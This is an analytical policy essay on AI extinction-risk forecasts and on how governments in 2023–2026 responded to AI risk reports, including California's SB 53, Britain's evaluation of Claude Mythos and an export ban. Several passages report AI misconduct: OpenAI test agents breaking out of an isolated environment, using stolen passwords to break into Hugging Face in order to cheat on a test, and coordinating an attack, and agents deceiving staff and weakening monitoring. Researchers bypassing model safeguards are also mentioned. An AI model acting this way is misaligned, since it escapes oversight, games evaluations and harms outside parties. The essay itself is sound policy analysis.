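The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether studying the same arguments at length brings people closer to agreement. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, described in *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*. Over four months, 80 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 89 experts made forecasts in four stages, with an incentive to be persuasive as well as accurate. Neither group persuaded the other much. At the end, the AI experts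 still put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 per cent, while the superforecasters put it at about 0.4 per cent.

Some readers suspected that the participants hadn't engaged seriously with AI, which was one topic among many. So in April and May 2023 the institute recruited 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and gave them eight weeks on that subject alone. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned specialists. The group considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity did not recover.

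| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Median time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 80 hours |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 31 hours |

The concerned group's estimate was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. The discussion was responsible for only part of this narrowing. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun paying attention to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March.

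Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the result. Both groups thought there was about a 90 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. They were also fairly close on the danger over the next thousand years, with the sceptics giving a median probability of 30 per cent to a set of very bad outcomes and the concerned group giving 40 per cent. But they differed on timing, as the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450.

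Rosenberg and colleagues trace the remaining gap to four expectations: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society will respond. RAND's report deals only with the third, so a concerned reader could accept all its points about warheads and remote islands without changing their estimate of the risk much.

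These expectations came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Field surveyed 111 AI specialists and found a similar division between those who see AI as a controllable tool and those who see it as an uncontrollable agent.

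The participants also looked for questions, to be settled by 2030, whose answers ought to change minds. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The answer was expected to shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. To see why even a good question achieves so little, take an example that Rosenberg and colleagues give of a sceptic who starts at 1 per cent and thinks the question has a 20 per cent chance of a yes. A yes would raise the estimate to 3.37 per cent and a no would lower it to 0.41:

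$$0.2 \times 3.37 + 0.8 \times 0.41 \approx 1.0$$

The sceptic expects their estimate to stay the same on average, as any consistent forecaster must. A yes answer would more than triple it but leave it far below 20 per cent.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities would persuade them, so tests of AI systems have a better chance of changing their minds than more essays do. Both groups also expected to change their minds if their peers did. This could start a cascade of the kind Kuran and Sunstein describe, though it's also sensible to pay attention when people whose reasoning you trust have learned something.

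*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested a much briefer exposure to argument. Each specialist read one of four short texts: three warnings about technology and an ordinary news article about AI. Afterwards they were slightly more concerned about AI risk, but the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 per text, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

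Field suggests that many sceptics don't know the research. In his survey, 63 per cent of respondents had at most heard the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as self-preservation. Those who knew it better were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that opinion. People who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the subject. The 2023 collaboration is the stronger test because its sceptics spent 80 hours reading and stayed sceptical.

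None of these researchers gave people a report like RAND's or the Delphi study. Ministers mostly come to the subject without a settled estimate of the risk, and may be easier to persuade than people who have argued about it for years.

### Can governments use the probabilities?

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that estimates of extinction risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. They say a government can trust a probability if it comes from a record of similar events, as an insurer's does, or from a well-tested theory, as the odds of an asteroid strike do. Because AI extinction has neither, they argue, estimates of it rest on personal judgment, and expressing that judgment as a number makes it look more solid than it is. ÓhÉigeartaigh likewise writes in *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, that any study of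 such rare or unprecedented events involves "deep uncertainty".

A forecaster's track record doesn't solve the problem, because rare events hardly ever come along to test it. Take two forecasters who judge 300 independent dangers. One gives each of them a 1 per cent chance and the other 0.1 per cent. Even if the first is right, the chance that none of the 300 happens is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

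so it takes hundreds of comparable dangers to expose an error of a factor of ten. Nobody has hundreds of comparable dangers for AI.

The obvious substitute is to ask who has forecast ordinary events well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* checked the 38 questions from its 2022 tournament whose answers were known. Experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. Both had badly underestimated AI. Systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the experts had given 8.6 per cent and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. That might seem to favour the more worried experts. But individual accuracy had no significant correlation with people's estimates of existential risk, so the results don't reveal whose estimates to believe. (The forecasters also expected too much of green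 technology, so they don't underestimate progress in everything.)

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can check these numbers, but defenders of forecasting make a good point in reply: governments act on probabilities whether or not anyone states them. In 1976 swine flu experts refused to give figures for much the same reason, and officials acted as though they were certain. People can at least challenge and revise a stated estimate. Stating estimates also exposes disagreement. Someone who puts a risk at 20 per cent and someone who puts it at 0.12 per cent might both call it "serious", and several sceptics in the 2023 study did call their own low estimates worryingly high. One of them saw no reason for policy to differ between a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of most people dying.

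That holds only for cheap measures. Suppose a measure would remove one hundredth of the risk, and an existential catastrophe would kill eight billion people. The measure would prevent 96,000 expected deaths at the sceptics' risk estimate of 0.12 per cent, and 16 million at the concerned group's estimate of 20 per cent.

| Cost of the measure | Cost per death prevented, at 0.12% | Cost per death prevented, at 20% |
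|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | about $10,000 | about $60 |
| $1 trillion | about $10 million | about $60,000 |
| $10 trillion | about $100 million | about $600,000 |

A billion dollars of safety research that worked this well would be a bargain on either estimate. A $10 trillion restriction on AI would be reasonable on the higher estimate and far too expensive on the lower one. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that the guess about how much risk the measure removes is as unreliable as the other estimates, and they prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of them. Most of Vermeer's recommendations meet that standard, but a long halt to AI development does not, because the decision depends on an estimate that two months of argument barely changed.

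## Have AI risk reports led governments to overreact or to hold back?

By early December 2026, no government had ordered a long halt to AI development, although consultants to the US State Department had recommended something close to one. Their report was one of several analyses of AI catastrophe that governments had commissioned, written or received since late 2023.

The British government published papers on "frontier AI", the most capable general-purpose models, shortly before hosting a summit on the subject in November 2023. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, wrote the State Department's report, published in March 2024. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put AI at the top of its annual recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the roughly 100 experts who wrote the International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026.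 A group of academics advised the governor of California. In April 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute tested a model called Claude Mythos Preview. In August OpenAI, METR and the research group Redwood Research reported on a break-in by AI agents at Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers store and share code.

The last column of the table is a judgement of how well the public record connects each analysis to what governments did next.

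| Analysis | What it found | What it asked for | What followed | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British papers, 2023 | Too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future systems | No particular law | A state institute to test models; a declaration by 28 countries and the EU | Moderate |
| Gladstone, 2024 | Danger from weapons and loss of control, "extinction-level" at worst | A legal cap on computing power for training; licences | No cap and no licensing law | None visible |
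| US-China commission, 2024 | China competing for leadership in AI | A national programme to build human-level AI first | A programme that uses AI for scientific research | Weak |
| International reports, 2025 and 2026 | Some harms well established, the worst ones disputed | Nothing, by design | No law clearly traceable to them | None visible |
| California report, 2025 | Possible severe and irreversible harm; too little disclosure | Disclosure, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, outside assessment | SB 53, with the first three | Strong |
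| Mythos evaluation, 2026 | Ability to take over a simulated company network without defenders | Basic security measures | Official letters asking for the same measures | Strong |
| Hugging Face reports, 2026 | Hundreds of agents joined an attack on an outside company | More public disclosure (METR's president, in September) | Hearings and voluntary practices | Hard to separate from the break-in |

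### What the early reports achieved

Gladstone's report called for more government action than the others but led to the least. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the report recommended that Congress outlaw training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, possibly just above what OpenAI's GPT-4 had needed. Developers of advanced models below that limit would need the government's permission to train and release them. The report also recommended that officials consider banning the publication of powerful models' "weights", the numbers needed to run a copy, with prison as a possible penalty.

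Greg Allen, a policy expert at a Washington research institute, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the cap without some outside shock. Shocks came in 2026, but the government still had not adopted a cap by December. The State Department had ordered the study for a narrower purpose, though: to help one of its bureaus decide whether to add AI to the dangers it monitors. The department never told TIME what the bureau decided, so the report may have had an effect outsiders can't see.

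The British government's AI policy was milder than the warnings in the papers published with it. The Government Office for Science wrote that there was too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from highly capable future systems. That same week the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, announced an institute to test new models, but said Britain would not "rush to regulate" and people need not lose sleep over the danger yet. The institute grew out of a taskforce he had set up months earlier, so the papers mostly explained a decision he had already made. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute in 2025.

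The US-China commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. A year later President Donald Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared its urgency to the Manhattan Project's. Federal agencies have since committed more than $5 billion to it, for 278 projects in fields such as medicine and electricity supply, according to the *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* from the news site Tech Policy Press (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The shared comparison is weak evidence that the report influenced the mission, because American politicians often invoke the Manhattan Project, and paying scientists to use AI is different from building a general intelligence. The commission's report was also barely a risk analysis, since it did not estimate how likely or how harmful an AI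 catastrophe would be.

Bengio's team deliberately made no recommendations. Two weeks after its first report came out in January 2025, Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration. It is hard to point to a decision these reports changed, though a shared account of the science may still influence officials slowly, without the effect being visible in any one law.

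### California's second attempt

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. It would also have let the state's attorney general sue them over catastrophes. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. He said regulation should rest on empirical evidence, and then asked a group of academics to provide it.

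The experts Governor Newsom convened when he vetoed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, delivered their final report in June 2025, and he signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The new law requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. It leaves out SB 1047's compulsory audits, shutdown requirement and liability for catastrophes.

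This is the clearest case of an AI risk report leading to a law. Governor Newsom commissioned the report after rejecting the first bill, the law contains several of the report's main proposals, and his office said the law built on its recommendations. But Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, and because AI companies had fought the first one hard, he had good reason to try a milder one even without the report. The report may mainly have given Newsom a respectable reason to sign the second bill. Even so, it helped replace a bill he considered unsupported by evidence with one he could defend.

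Lawmakers soon returned to the idea of outside audits. Mondaq's *AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of frontier models. Illinois legislators passed it before the public knew about the Hugging Face break-in, so the break-in can't have prompted it. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, which set up state systems for certifying independent evaluators and registering AI auditors.

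### Britain tests Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and suggested that it was too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The AI Security Institute, which Sunak had founded, ran its own tests and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

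The testers also had Mythos attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. But the network had no defenders or defensive software, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so the AI Security Institute said it could not be sure whether Mythos could attack well-defended systems. It advised organisations to install updates, control access and keep proper logs.

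Officials passed this on unevenly. In *AI cyber threats*, an open letter to business leaders dated 15 April, the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) called the model "substantially more capable" at cyber offence than any the institute had assessed. They did not mention the missing defenders. Six days later, Black (2026) wrote to operators of essential services on behalf of Ofcom, the communications regulator. Her letter, *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI*, cited the same evaluation but described the model as "incrementally more capable", though she also called it a clear escalation. The first letter strengthened the message and the second partly weakened it. This is consistent with the theory of social amplification, but the theory does not predict it.

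The ministers also wrote that AI capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously, which means an eightfold increase in a year instead of slightly less than threefold. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* shows how unsettled the figure was. The institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. Mythos and a rival model then beat the faster trend, and it was unclear whether they had started a new trend or made a single jump.

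Despite their alarming tone, Kendall and Jarvis asked for little. They wanted company boards to discuss cyber risk, businesses to obtain a basic security certificate, and everyone to follow the National Cyber Security Centre's free advice. They said they would recommend the same steps against ordinary hackers. Ofcom likewise relied on duties that operators already had.

The response was proportionate. Most successful attacks exploit old software and weak passwords, so the measures are worth their modest cost even if Mythos could not beat a competent defender. Leaving out the caveat was a fault in the letter, but it did little harm because none of the ministers' requests depended on the caveat. The omission would have mattered a great deal if they had proposed banning the model.

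Sceptics thought the alarm itself was excessive. The journalist Tom Quinn wrote that it was still unclear whether Mythos posed the threat that Anthropic claimed. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* notes the argument that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. That counts against the most dramatic predictions, but a few months without a catastrophe could mean either that the danger was small or that defenders contained it.

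### From a briefing to an export ban

American officials learned about Mythos from Anthropic, which briefed senior members of the Trump administration in April. Until then, the administration had mostly tried to prevent regulation. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes how Trump had ordered federal agencies the previous December to challenge state AI laws, which he justified by the need to keep pace with China.

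After the briefing, the White House drafted an order that asked companies to give the government access to new models for up to 90 days before release. Lau and Frame (2026), in *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that officials familiar with the draft linked it to worries about AI and national security that the briefing had increased. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May but postponed the signing, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among those who had objected.

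Trump signed a milder version of the executive order on 2 June. It cut the access period to 30 days and ruled out compulsory licences (Mondaq, *Trump Administration And House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*). *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance* (Cameron, 2026) still treated it as a sharp change of direction. The administration seems to have gone from opposing oversight to requesting it because of the evidence about Mythos, then partly retreated because of industry lobbying.

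Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a far more drastic step when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using two related models it had released, Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order* that Anthropic shut both models down for everyone because it had no way to check users' nationality as they logged in.

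*Reauthorized*, from the newsletter AI Central, traces the ban to Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic spent two weeks showing that the same method produced comparable results on an older Claude model, GPT-5.5 and a Chinese model. *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (Zimmermann, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary then decided that safeguards were good enough to let some companies and agencies use Mythos again. He withdrew all the controls on 30 June.

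### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them so that it could measure their full hacking ability. HotHardware's *Lawmakers Push AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI Security Breach* reports that the models were in an isolated environment whose only outside link was a server that supplied software packages. They found an unknown flaw in that server and reached the internet through it. They then used stolen passwords and further flaws to get into Hugging Face to look for material that would help them cheat on the test.

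METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Risk analysis partly caused the incident, because OpenAI's test, which was meant to measure a danger, turned it into a real attack on another company.

To separate the effect of the August reports from that of the break-in, it helps to put events in order.

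| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 July | The White House announces Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI discovers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI accepts responsibility; Senator Mark Warner introduces a bill on testing models before release |
| 23 July | Two members of the House introduce the AI Kill Switch Act |
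| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish their reports |
| 4 September | The authors of the California, New York and Illinois safety laws ask companies for a joint safety pact |
| Mid-September | Ten members of the House ask their leaders for quick legislation |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign a voluntary accord |
| 30 September | A Senate subcommittee holds a hearing on "rogue AI" |
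| 16 October | Three federal agencies publish ten voluntary practices for testing AI agents |

The Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the largest developers to shut a system down in an emergency, with fines of up to $20 million a day for refusing. Its sponsors introduced it a month before the reports came out, so the break-in is a much more likely cause. Warner's bill appeared on the day OpenAI came forward, so he almost certainly wrote it earlier. Gold Eagle came from Trump's order of 2 June. Earlier worry about models like Mythos probably did more to prompt both Warner's bill and Gold Eagle.

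The reports may have had more effect in September. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* describes the letter in which the ten House members called the incidents "warning shots" and complained that OpenAI had taken roughly a week to learn of the break-in, a detail that only an investigation would turn up. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) records that the state legislators also used the phrase "warning shot". But there was a lot of other AI news in September. A researcher resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, companies disclosed several more incidents, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down.

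At the Senate hearing, Chris Painter, METR's president, asked for more public information about what models can do, how well safeguards work and what goes wrong. Krishnan (2026) reports in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* that several senators agreed with him. The chairman, Josh Hawley, was more interested in making developers pay for the harm their products cause. The hearing ended without agreement on next steps.

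The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is even harder to attribute to the reports, because Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the commission sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about security incidents and safeguards, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

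In mid-September Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", and Axios reported his view that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong, smart president. Two weeks later he signed an accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI. The companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the findings. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", and Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that a company could stop being morally bound. In early December the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) still described the accord as voluntary.

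### What changed local officials' minds

Two surveys give clearer evidence of what influences officials. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and 504 in spring 2023, after the release.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
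| All officials who wanted government to regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who did | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who did | 75% | 84% |
| Officials who expected AI's overall effect by 2100 to be negative | 35% | 55% |

The overall rise of 18 points has a margin of error of about 6, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The reports discussed here can't have caused it because none of them existed yet. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but acknowledge they can't rule out other influences. Well-known researchers had also begun issuing public warnings that spring, and the surveys can't separate the effect of those warnings from the effect of ChatGPT.

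Support rose almost three times as much among Republican officials as among Democrats. This is evidence against the view that party or worldview fixes attitudes to risk, though Democrats' support had less room to rise. Across the two surveys, 52 per cent of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, so they might well welcome a good report. But local officials don't regulate frontier models, and the surveys measured the policies they favoured rather than their actions.

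### Did governments regulate too soon?

The June export ban is the best evidence that AI risk reports have led governments to overreact. The Commerce Department shut down a product worldwide because of a weakness that other models shared, and it could have checked those models first. The order even applied to Anthropic's foreign employees. A defender could say that an official who thinks a dangerous tool is in use should stop it first and investigate afterwards, and that a ban of under three weeks is easy to reverse. That argument would justify a pause of a few days better than such a broad order. AI Central calls the episode a false alarm, although its account of the tests follows Anthropic's. The officials were reacting to a single reported flaw, and a fuller analysis that included comparisons ended the ban.

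Formally voluntary rules can also restrict companies more than they appear to. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the review framework that followed Trump's June order amounts to "de facto" licensing. The government had not published the framework by mid-October. If companies dare not release a model without approval, they face much of the burden of licensing without knowing the rules.

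The state laws don't look much like an overreaction. They require some of the world's richest companies to publish plans, report accidents and, in Illinois, hire an auditor. California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the one state bill that went much further.

### Did they do too little?

Governments held back if they passed up clearly useful measures that would have imposed little burden. The ten practices of October are a good example. The agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks, and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Four days later OpenAI disclosed that agents doing internal coding work had tried to deceive staff and taken steps to weaken the company's monitoring. Following the practices would be a small burden on a developer compared with the harm from an attack on outsiders, yet they remained voluntary after months of incidents.

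*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. In October the official in charge of Trump's new "Super Intelligence Force" promised an assessment of AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the beginning of February 2027. More study is reasonable when officials don't know what to do, but it is a weak excuse for delaying rules that the government's own agencies already recommend.

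Voters seem to want governments to do more. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of invented regulatory proposals, and people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose one that put safety ahead of innovation. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs preferred safety less strongly, and politicians mostly come from that group. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll after the November elections in which 56 per cent of American voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, though, so many voters may have been thinking of electricity bills. Public opinion also can't establish what response the evidence justified.

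The argument that governments have done too little is strong for measures that impose little burden, such as compulsory incident reporting. It is much weaker for shutdowns and long pauses, because whether those are justified depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Four months is also a short time for a legislature to act, and the state laws already bind the largest developers to some extent.

### Did the reports speed up a race?

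A report that describes an AI system as powerful enough to be dangerous also gives governments a reason to want it. Within weeks of the Mythos evaluation, one of the two ministers who had signed the British letter asked AI companies to help build automated national cyber defences, which he called a "generational endeavour", according to HT World's *AI companies urged to work with UK government on national cyber defence* (2026). In May the Pentagon agreed with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks. The National Security Agency and the military's Cyber Command set up a joint task force to speed up the safe use of frontier models. A few days after his June order, Trump signed a memorandum directing military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, according to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

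Better defences against hacking are a sensible response to better hackers, so not all of this is a harmful race. The timing is a bigger reason to doubt that the evaluation drove the response. Trump was citing competition with China in December 2025, four months before anyone outside Anthropic's circle had heard of Mythos. According to Lau, Frame and Lennett's *April 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), his administration's April budget proposal raised military spending on AI and cut the agency that protects civilian networks. Officials must have drafted most of that proposal before the evaluation. As with the American missile build-up of 1961, the government seems to have wanted more capability regardless of the latest analysis.

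Fear of losing the AI race held back regulation, most plainly when Trump postponed the May order. This is good evidence that rivalry weakens the response to risk reports, but not that the reports cause the rivalry. Only the US-China commission's report openly called for a race, and Congress has not funded the programme it recommended.

### How much evidence should come first?

Newsom's veto raised the question of how much a government should know before it regulates, which researchers have since debated. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the California report, argued in *Science* in 2025 that AI policy should rest on scientific evidence. An earlier proposal by Bommasani and others asked governments to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with other tools. They also wanted governments to help produce evidence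 rather than wait for it, for example by encouraging tests before release, requiring companies to disclose more and protecting independent researchers.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to the broader movement in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, also in 2025. They agree that evidence is invaluable but argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to systematically neglect some risks, particularly new ones and those that are hard to measure. They point out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s delayed regulation by demanding more evidence. The AI companies that would face the rules also hold most of the evidence. Casper and colleagues therefore think that a government's first regulatory goal should be to make risks easier to find, and list 15 ways to do it.

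The two groups largely agree on what to do first, and a simple calculation shows why. Suppose that a licensing system would cost $10 billion a year, and would avert $50 billion of damage a year if a suspected danger is real. Officials think there is a 10 per cent chance that it is. The expected benefit is $5 billion, half the cost, so they should not introduce licensing yet. But suppose that a reporting rule costing $100 million would reveal within a year whether the danger is real. If it is, they can then introduce licensing and gain $40 billion a year. In billions of dollars, the expected gain in each later year is

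$$0.1 \times (50 - 10) = 4$$

Evidence that is far too weak to justify the expensive rule can easily justify the cheap one. (The figures are invented.)

They disagree about dangers that a reporting rule would not reveal in time. Reports of small accidents can help people anticipate larger ones, but a catastrophe might happen without smaller accidents first, or might be impossible to undo. People who think this likely will want some costly precautions before there is proof, while those who expect signs of danger to appear gradually can wait for that proof.

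Both sides can cite events from 2026. The export ban supports Bommasani and colleagues, because a test of marginal risk would have shown that Fable 5 added little to what other models could do. Casper and colleagues can cite the break-in, because outsiders learned of OpenAI's role only when the company told them. The House members complained in their letter that the public had to depend on "self-selected" reporting of this kind.

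The same dispute has arisen over the bills that Congress may take up in 2027, when Democrats will control both houses while Trump remains president. In October Anthropic circulated a draft under which outside evaluators would test frontier models and report imminent dangers within 72 hours. The Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if it created a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage. The word "imminent" makes this a high bar. The government probably could not block a model with a 1 per cent chance of killing a million people some years from now, even though it would cause 10,000 deaths on average. Safety advocates attacked the draft as too weak, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

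Representative Lori Trahan was meanwhile reworking a rival bill, the FRONTIER Act. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Her Republican co-author had not yet agreed to the changes.
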